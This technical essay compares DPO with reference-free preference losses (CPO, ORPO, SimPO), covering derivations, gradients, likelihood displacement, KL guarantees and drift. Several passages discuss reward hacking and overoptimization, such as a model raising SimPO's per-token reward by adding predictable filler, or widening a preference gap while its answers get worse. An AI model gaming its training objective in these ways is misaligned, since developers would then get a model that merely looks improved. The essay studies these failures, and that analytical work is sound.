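# Preference training without a reference model: drift, degenerate outputs, lost capabilities and the cost saved

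## What the reference model does in preference training, and what replaces it

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers take a model that can already answer prompts and train it on comparisons between responses, so that it becomes more likely to produce the kind people prefer and less likely to produce the kind they reject. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method of the same name (DPO). DPO uses the model being trained and a frozen reference model, which is usually a copy of the first model as it was before this training began. The reference model's probabilities are used to calculate the loss, the number that training reduces.

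Running a second model as a reference takes memory and computation, and in 2024 several groups published preference losses that don't need one, including contrastive preference optimization (CPO), odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). These losses, called reference-free objectives, depend only on the trained model's probabilities. But the reference model keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and removing it may make the trained model worse.

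### Probabilities, starting models and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

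$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its number of tokens, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 give a response a probability of 0.0625 and a log-probability of about −2.77. Each additional token can only lower the log-probability, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. Length normalization removes this effect by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. The average in this example is about −0.92 per token, and a 3,000-token response with the same mix of probabilities would have the same average.

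In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable by minimizing $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. This loss has no term that lowers the probability of a bad response. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small open model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and found that the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the preferred ones.

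Unlike an SFT example, a preference pair gives one prompt both a chosen response $y_w$ (for "winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "losing"). Human labellers may pick the winner, but often another model does. For some of its experiments, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate model, and kept the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. This happened once, before preference training began, so it is still offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses. Online training uses responses that the model samples as it learns.

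The starting model is the model before preference training, usually after SFT. In practice, the term covers different kinds of model. Meng and colleagues began some runs from models they had fine-tuned themselves on open data, and others from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers had already tuned them extensively and had not disclosed everything they did. Some starting models may therefore have already been through preference training.

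### How the reference enters DPO

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, on human comparisons. They then adjust the language model to maximize the score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

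In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over responses from $\pi_\theta$, and it is zero when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence.

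Drift is the movement of the trained model's output distribution away from the starting model's. It is not necessarily harmful, since a model that learns to give better answers also drifts. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for limiting it. First, the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained to judge, so once the trained model has drifted far, a high score may not indicate a good response. This can lead to reward hacking, in which training improves its objective without improving the responses. Second, an unconstrained model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, and the penalty on drift helps preserve variety.

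DPO begins from the same objective but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

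The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the equation round and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's. Fitting the trained model to the preference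 pairs then means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where the average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset.

For each response, the loss uses the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen response's ratio increases relative to the rejected response's. When training begins from the reference model, both ratios equal one, so every pair has the same initial loss, $\log 2$, however probable its responses are. The reference model thus acts as a separate offset for each pair.

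This formula has no KL term. Liu and colleagues describe the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, which is weaker than a penalty that the training code computes and applies at every step.

The reference model also needs to suit the data. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that produced the responses as the reference when they have it. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that.

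### Three losses without a reference

CPO came out of machine translation research. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) objected that DPO takes twice the memory, because it holds two models, and twice the time, because it runs both. That estimate is high. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less run time and 10% less peak memory than an ordinary DPO implementation. Developers can also avoid much of the extra memory and computation while keeping the reference model. If the model is frozen and the dataset is fixed, the reference scores never change, so developers can compute the reference log-probabilities in one pass before training and store them.

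Xu and colleagues replaced the reference with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability, so that the two reference terms in DPO's loss cancel. To what remained they added the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

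The second part is a likelihood term, which raises the probability of the chosen response whatever happens to the rejected one. Xu and colleagues derive it from a requirement that the model stay close to the distribution of preferred translations, so it keeps the model close to the training data rather than to the starting model. They also prove that the uniform-reference loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal model that already matches the preferred data perfectly. The proof therefore doesn't show that the trained model will stay close to the SFT model that developers actually start with.

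ORPO drops the separate SFT stage as well as the reference. Hong and colleagues train a pretrained model on preference pairs in a single step. They write $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the exponential of the average log-probability per token, define the odds of a response as $P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

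The first part is again a likelihood term. The weight $\lambda$ on the comparison was small in their main runs, 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.2 for Llama-2-7B, consistent with their view that a minor penalty on the rejected style is enough. They explain odds of $k$ as the model being $k$ times more likely to produce the response than not to. This is imprecise because $P_\theta$ is a per-token average, not the probability of the whole response. The three-token example above has a $P_\theta$ of about 0.40, which gives "odds" of 0.66, but its true odds are about 0.07. When Meng and colleagues compared ORPO with other methods, they started it from the same SFT models as the rest because they had found that this worked better than starting from the pretrained ones.

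SimPO has neither a reference nor a likelihood term. Its argument against DPO goes beyond cost. When a model generates text there is no reference model in play, so DPO trains one quantity while generation depends on another. Meng and colleagues checked the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by DPO's own reward. In almost half of them, the chosen response still had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. They made that average the reward:

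$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\tfrac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\tfrac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Each of the first two terms is an average-likelihood reward, which is a response's mean log-probability per token times $\beta$. The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. For their Mistral-7B model trained on open data, Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.0 and $\gamma$ to 1.6. The target gap in mean log-probability is therefore 0.8, meaning a typical token in the chosen response would be about 2.2 times as probable as one in the rejected response. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that without a reference model as a constraint, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate into repetitive, runaway or meaningless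 text, although they saw no such collapse with proper tuning.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sorted DPO and its relatives by their components. For these four losses their classification comes to this:

| Loss | Reference model | Length normalization | Likelihood term | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | no |
| CPO | no | no | yes | no |
| ORPO | no | yes | yes | no |
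| SimPO | no | yes | no | yes |

"Reference-free" therefore covers two different kinds of objective. CPO and ORPO both include a likelihood term, which pushes up the probability of the chosen response. SimPO depends only on the difference between two rewards, which can widen even while the probabilities of both responses fall, so results for CPO or ORPO are weak evidence about SimPO, and vice versa. Including a likelihood term is a separate choice from dropping the reference model, and Meng and colleagues also trained a version of SimPO with one added.

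Whether a method counts as reference-free is not always clear. Zhao and colleagues list an earlier method, SLiC-HF, as having an SFT reference, but the loss given for it by both Meng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues contains only the trained model's probabilities.

$\beta$ has different meanings in DPO and SimPO, so its values can't be compared directly. In DPO, it comes from the KL penalty and controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. SimPO has no reference, so $\beta$ only scales the average-likelihood reward. Meng and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, and later used 10 for SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Length normalization explains much of the gap. On a 200-token response, a SimPO $\beta$ of 2.0 puts a weight of 0.01 on each token's log-probability,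 which equals the lowest value they tried for DPO.

### What the tests measure

Two common benchmarks measure abilities that preference training might damage. GSM8K tests mathematics with school-level word problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects.

The other two measure what preference training is supposed to improve. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. The length-controlled win rate is adjusted so that length alone does not raise the score. Arena-Hard uses the same judge on 500 technical problem-solving queries, but compares the responses with those of an older GPT-4 and does not penalize length.

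Adjusting for response length can reverse a ranking. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with both methods, CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (28.8% vs. 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% vs. 26.8%). CPO's responses were about 80% longer.

Comparing GSM8K scores before and after training cannot show which losses come from removing the reference model and which come from preference training itself. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training and 50.7% after SimPO, which has no reference model. But DPO, which has one, lowered the same model's score to 49.8%, and CPO, which has no reference model but does have a likelihood term, left it at 67.4%.

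## What the loss functions permit

DPO and SimPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's math performance by about the same amount, although only DPO has a reference model. This could be because both losses depend on the difference between two responses. Neither loss sets a level for the chosen response's probability or includes a term for responses outside the dataset.

### The reference as an offset within each pair

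Meng and colleagues rearranged DPO's loss so that everything the reference model contributes sits in a single number. For one pair, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$, which stays the same throughout training. It occupies the position that the target margin $\gamma$ has in SimPO. But SimPO has one positive $\gamma$ for the whole dataset, whereas $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ differs from pair to pair and is negative whenever the reference model finds the rejected response more probable than the chosen one.

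The offset is often negative, meaning that the starting model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) used a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 preference pairs with responses from various language models and scores from GPT-4. The starting model gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out pairs.

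The offset affects how much each pair counts. Training changes the parameters in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient, and for these two losses the gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[d_\theta \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[s_\theta \Big(\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

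Both push the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weights $d_\theta$ and $s_\theta$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how strongly a pair counts. Write $\ell(y)$ for a response's average log-probability per token under the trained model. Then

$$d_\theta = \sigma\big(-\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad s_\theta = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big)$$

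Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for a Llama-3-8B model that they had fine-tuned on open data. With these settings, if the starting model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.4 per token and the rejected one −0.9, which is the wrong order, SimPO's weight on the pair starts at $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. If the two averages were swapped, the weight would start at 0.5, and if the chosen response were ahead by 1.5, it would start at 0.12. DPO's weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the trained model and the reference model are still identical. SimPO therefore gives more weight, from the first step, to pairs that the starting model ranks the wrong way.

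SimPO and DPO also require different amounts of movement to bring a pair's weight down to 0.12. Under SimPO, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 1.5, wherever the pair began. The badly ranked pair has to move by 2.0 per token, while a pair that begins with a gap of 1.5 doesn't have to move at all. Under DPO, with 100-token responses and a $\beta$ of 0.01, every pair has to shift by 2.0 per token, including those already in the right order.

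SimPO's concentration on pairs where the starting model disagrees with the label is useful if the disagreement exposes a real weakness in the model, but not if the label is wrong. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, object that SimPO treats all pairs equally because it has no prior information about how hard each one is. SimPO does set the same target for every pair, but its weights differ between pairs from the start.

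DPO's offset also allows the loss to fall without changing the order of the two responses. If training moves the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses from −1.4 and −0.9 to −1.4 and −1.2, the rejected response is still more probable, but DPO's reward now ranks the pair correctly because the gap has narrowed. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that with $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's reward ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly, while the model's own probabilities ranked 49.5% correctly. With $\beta$ at 0.005, the figures were 76.6% and 70.4%.

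If $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already works as a margin, adding SimPO's fixed margin to DPO should do little. When Meng and colleagues added it, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 15.1% to 15.2% for the Mistral-7B model trained on open data and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Adding length normalization to DPO gave 21.0% for the first model, close to SimPO's 21.5%, so most of SimPO's advantage there was available without removing the reference model. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, normalization lowered DPO's win rate to 21.7%, well below SimPO's 32.1%. Meng and colleagues point out that chosen and rejected responses differed systematically in length only in the first model's data.

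Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a fixed margin could replace much of what the reference model does. When they trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, with DPO, the batch average of $\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$ stayed within a fairly narrow range. This is weak support because averaging over a batch cancels the differences between pairs, which are what distinguish $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from a constant.

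The weights offer some protection against degeneration. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without $d_\theta$, which weights every pair equally throughout training, could make the model degenerate. SimPO has no reference model but keeps a similar weight, which shrinks as a pair's gap widens.

### Both probabilities can fall

A difference can widen while both of its terms fall. Suppose a pair has two 100-token responses, with averages of −1.0 for the chosen one and −1.1 for the rejected one, and that training moves these to −1.5 and −3.5. The chosen response as a whole is now about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less probable than it was. The losses change as follows:

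| Loss | Settings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| SimPO | $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| CPO | $\beta = 0.01$ | 100.64 | 150.13 |
| ORPO | $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.06 | 1.51 |

This counts as a large improvement under both DPO and SimPO. Subtracting the same amount from both responses' log-probabilities doesn't change DPO's loss, and subtracting the same amount from both responses' average per-token log-probabilities doesn't change SimPO's. DPO's reference model sets a baseline for the gap between the two log-probabilities, but no minimum for either one.

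The CPO and ORPO losses rise because of their likelihood terms. CPO's term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so it rises by 50, while the comparison lowers the loss by only about 0.5. ORPO's term is an average and rises by 0.5, while the comparison lowers the loss by 0.05. ORPO's protection therefore depends on $\lambda$, the weight on the comparison. At $\lambda = 1$ the two effects almost cancel, and at $\lambda = 2$, the largest value that Meng and colleagues tried, ORPO's loss would drop from 2.24 to 1.71.

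A lower loss at the end point doesn't prove that training would go there, especially since both gradients push the chosen response up. The trouble is that the two responses share the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. One small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the chosen response's log-probability under DPO by approximately

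$$\eta\, \beta\, d_\theta \left( \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \right)$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when a parameter change that makes one response more likely also does so for the other. If it exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely, because pushing the rejected response down lowers the chosen one more than its own upward push raises it. The gap between the two still widens, because its change is proportional to $\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, which can't be negative.

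The reference model enters this expression only through $d_\theta$, which is always positive, so it can change the size of the step on a pair but can't turn a fall in the chosen response's probability into a rise. SimPO's expression has the same form, with each gradient divided by the response's length. In real training, thousands of pairs act on the same parameters, so the reference model can still affect the outcome by changing how much each pair contributes.

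*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement" and reports that it can shift probability to responses with the opposite meaning, so that training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe. This happens when the two responses in a pair are too similar. The paper derives a measure of this similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's internal vectors for the two responses. Filtering high-scoring pairs out of the training data prevented the harmful outcome. The work concerns DPO, so these failures happened with a reference model in the loss.

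With SimPO, the average log-probability of chosen responses also fell when Meng and colleagues raised the target margin. They connect this displacement to mathematics, where a right and a wrong answer can differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Liu, Liu and Cohan found that token probabilities generally decreased after DPO training. When both responses in a pair become less likely, other text must become more likely, and neither the SimPO nor the DPO loss specifies what that text should be.

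### Raising an average without improving a response

Because SimPO's reward uses the average log-probability per token, a model can also raise it by adding predictable filler that doesn't improve the answer. Suppose the tokens in a 20-token answer average −1.0, and the model adds 80 tokens of filler at −0.05 each. The average rises to −0.24. With $\beta = 2$, the reward rises from −2.0 to −0.48, a gain of more than the target margin of 1.

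A reward based on the total log-probability would instead fall from −20 to −24 before multiplying by $\beta$. DPO's reward would not change if the reference model found the filler just as predictable, because each filler token would have a ratio of one and add nothing.

In offline training, the model can't directly raise its reward by adding filler, because the responses are fixed. Training changes the probability of each token but can't add tokens, so filler can raise a chosen response's reward only if it is already in the dataset. Training on the model's own samples makes this possible again, because the model then writes the text being scored.

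The fixed dataset doesn't determine how a change in a response's average log-probability is spread over its tokens. To lower a 100-token rejected response's average by 2.0, training could lower every token's log-probability by 2.0, or it could lower ten tokens by 20 each, making them about 500 million times less probable, and leave the other ninety unchanged. SimPO's loss is the same in both cases, and so is DPO's. The ten tokens may be ordinary ones that good responses need too. Real DPO runs tend towards uneven changes. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that the probabilities of a small share of the vocabulary changed greatly, and that this share grew as they lowered $\beta$.

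In offline training, reward hacking looks like a gap between chosen and rejected responses that keeps widening after the model's own answers stop improving. Meng and colleagues saw this as they raised $\gamma$. The reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

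Çağatan and Akgün produced a more severe case by training Pythia-1B with SimPO to summarize posts, at a learning rate known to suit DPO. Every run overoptimized, their term for a model getting worse as training improves its objective. The log-probabilities of the training responses fell steeply, and larger margins made the problem worse. They chose a small model and an easy task because they expected overoptimization there, and SimPO did much better at a lower learning rate. But the run with a margin of zero also overoptimized, so the target margin is not the only cause.

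### The entropy bonus behind a log-probability reward

Another way to see what the reference model contributes is to go back to the KL-penalized objective from which DPO comes. The penalty has two parts:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] = \beta\, H[\pi_\theta] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $H[\pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. The first part is a bonus for variety, and the second is a bonus for responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. If the reference is uniform, as in the derivation of CPO, the second part is the same for every response, so only the entropy bonus has an effect.

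Liu, Liu and Cohan prove the correspondence in full. They start from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, H[\pi(y \mid x)]$$

and show that its solution is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\big(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\big)$. This is DPO's solution with the reference model's probability missing. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$. As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses, and the resulting loss on a pair is

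$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss is CPO's comparison without the likelihood term. Liu, Liu and Cohan also prove that a reward of this form can represent any preferences the Bradley–Terry model allows, so dropping the reference model doesn't limit which preferences a model can learn.

Removing the reference model changes which other outputs the trained model may produce. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are roughly $10^{448}$ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. The entropy-regularized solution weights each string by its reward alone, so the reward of one good response would have to exceed that of the meaningless strings by about $1{,}031\beta$ to outweigh them all together. In the KL version, the reference model already assigns meaningless strings tiny probabilities, and the reward only has to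 separate responses that the reference model might plausibly give.

A trained model doesn't reach the theoretical solution, because training starts from a fluent model and uses a limited number of pairs. Liu, Liu and Cohan got their best result for this loss with an unusually large $\beta$ of 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO, and suggest that the larger entropy bonus helped to prevent degeneration. A simpler explanation may be that training mostly puts each pair's responses in the right order and then has little further effect on them. At $\beta = 100$, a pair's weight drops below 1% once the chosen response's total log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by 0.05.

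Çağatan and Akgün extend the result to SimPO. They follow the same derivation with a constant $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, cancel $Z(x)$, and then replace $\alpha$ with $\beta/|y|$ to get the average-likelihood reward. The last step doesn't follow, because if $\alpha$ depends on the length of the response, $\alpha \log Z(x)$ does too, and it no longer cancels when the chosen and rejected responses have different lengths.

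A different derivation nearly rescues the conclusion. Put the length into the objective from the beginning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \tfrac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives

$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \tfrac{\beta}{|y|} + c(x)$$

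where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It cancels between the two responses, but $\beta/|y|$ doesn't. The difference in reward is SimPO's difference plus $\beta\,(1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|)$. With $\beta = 2$ and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the extra term is 0.01, which is negligible beside a margin of 1. With responses of 5 and 100 tokens it is 0.38. So SimPO without its margin is a close approximation to this objective for long responses and a poor one for very short ones. The bonus is also no longer the entropy. It is the average surprise per token, which doesn't increase just because a response is longer.

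The target margin $\gamma$ is harder to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Çağatan and Akgün say that SimPO inherits DPO's guarantees, including consistency with that model, but this fails when $\gamma$ is positive. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and $\gamma = 1$. SimPO's formula gives each a probability of 0.27 of being preferred to the other, although the two probabilities should add up to one. In practice, the margin exaggerates the difference in reward. If people prefer one response 75% of the time, minimizing the loss gives a reward gap of 1.10 without a margin and about 1.78 with a margin of 1.

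The entropy bonus is not a substitute for the KL penalty. It discourages a model from becoming too certain but does not penalize it for moving away from the starting model, and in Çağatan and Akgün's own online experiments it failed to prevent reward hacking.

### How far DPO's KL guarantee extends

DPO's derivation has a weakness too. Its formula for the best model covers every possible response, but training fits that formula only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally long, and the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B. Consider two models that training might produce:

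| | A | B | C | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First trained model | 0.792 | 0.108 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Second trained model | 0.0088 | 0.0012 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

Suppose one model has learned to prefer response A to response B, while another nearly always gives response C, which nobody has compared with anything. If A is about 7.3 times as probable as B in both models, they have the same DPO loss and the same SimPO loss. An explicit KL penalty would differ between them. If the reference model had given C a probability of one in a million, the second model's KL divergence from it would be about 13.6, but the DPO loss would still be the same for both models.

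*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) turns this into a condition on the data. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the offline responses came. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \leq C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

for any model $\pi$ that training might produce. Every response that such a model could give must then be reasonably likely to appear in the data. In the example, C never appears, so the ratio is infinite. The paper proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage for their performance guarantee. The same holds for identity preference optimization (IPO), which drives the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely.

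Online reinforcement learning needs only a weaker condition, that the reference model covers models within a certain KL divergence of it. This makes sense because online training samples from the current model and applies the penalty to those samples. A model that drifted towards C would start producing C and be penalized.

No realistic dataset comes near global coverage, since it holds only a few of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt. A DPO model still need not end up like the second one in the table, because the theorem describes the worst case, and a model that starts from the reference and takes small steps may well stay close to it. That closeness would come from how training proceeds, so a SimPO model trained from the same starting point with small steps can benefit too. If coverage were good, the reference model would make a clear theoretical difference, because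 DPO would recover a model tied to its reference and SimPO would not.

A KL penalty may be too weak even when training enforces it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak to prevent overfitting. KL divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten, that response adds about 1.15 to the KL divergence, but 10,000 to the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence, which averages the ratio itself.

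KL divergence is even less sensitive to text that a model stops producing, because it is averaged over the model's own samples. Liu, Liu and Cohan note that lowering a token's log-probability by 10 makes the token about 22,000 times less probable. If the reference model gave that token a probability of 1% at some position, suppressing it that much while keeping the other tokens in proportion would add only about 0.01 to the KL divergence there. A constraint on whole responses therefore allows extreme changes to the probabilities of particular tokens.

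Huang and colleagues propose $\chi^2$-preference optimization ($\chi$PO), a one-line change to DPO that adds the stronger divergence. They prove that its performance depends on how well the data cover a single good model, whereas the guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every model. Regularizing with both divergences adds the probability ratio to its logarithm in DPO's reward. The added term penalizes responses that have become much more probable than under the reference model, but does little about responses that have become less probable. In the earlier example where both probabilities fell, both ratios end up so close to zero that the added terms have almost no effect, and the loss still drops from 0.69 to 0.14.

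The experimental support for $\chi$PO is in dispute. According to Çağatan and Akgün, Huang and colleagues reported that $\chi$PO maintained its performance over several passes through the data, while DPO collapsed after one. Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce this, but they report the failure in one sentence without describing the runs, so it casts only some doubt on the experiments. It doesn't affect the proof. They also conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimization. The three-response example confirms that a reference model isn't sufficient. The claim that it isn't necessary is empirical and rests on SimPO's good results when the learning rate is low enough.

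## How far the trained model moves from its starting point

Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the trained model close to its starting point, so whether it stays close has to be measured. Meng and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the trained and starting models for both SimPO and DPO, using their Mistral-7B model trained on open data. They call SimPO's divergence "reasonably small" and attribute this to a low learning rate, a preference dataset covering many kinds of task, and the ability of large language models to learn new material without forgetting the old.

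Raising $\beta$ reduced the divergence for both losses, but more sharply for DPO. This is probably because the shift DPO requires for each pair is proportional to $1/\beta$, so with a very large $\beta$ the model hardly has to move. In SimPO, raising $\beta$ with $\gamma$ fixed only reduces the margin by which the chosen response must lead the rejected one. If the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −1.4 per token and the rejected one at −0.9, the model still has to close that gap of 0.5 per token, however large $\beta$ is.

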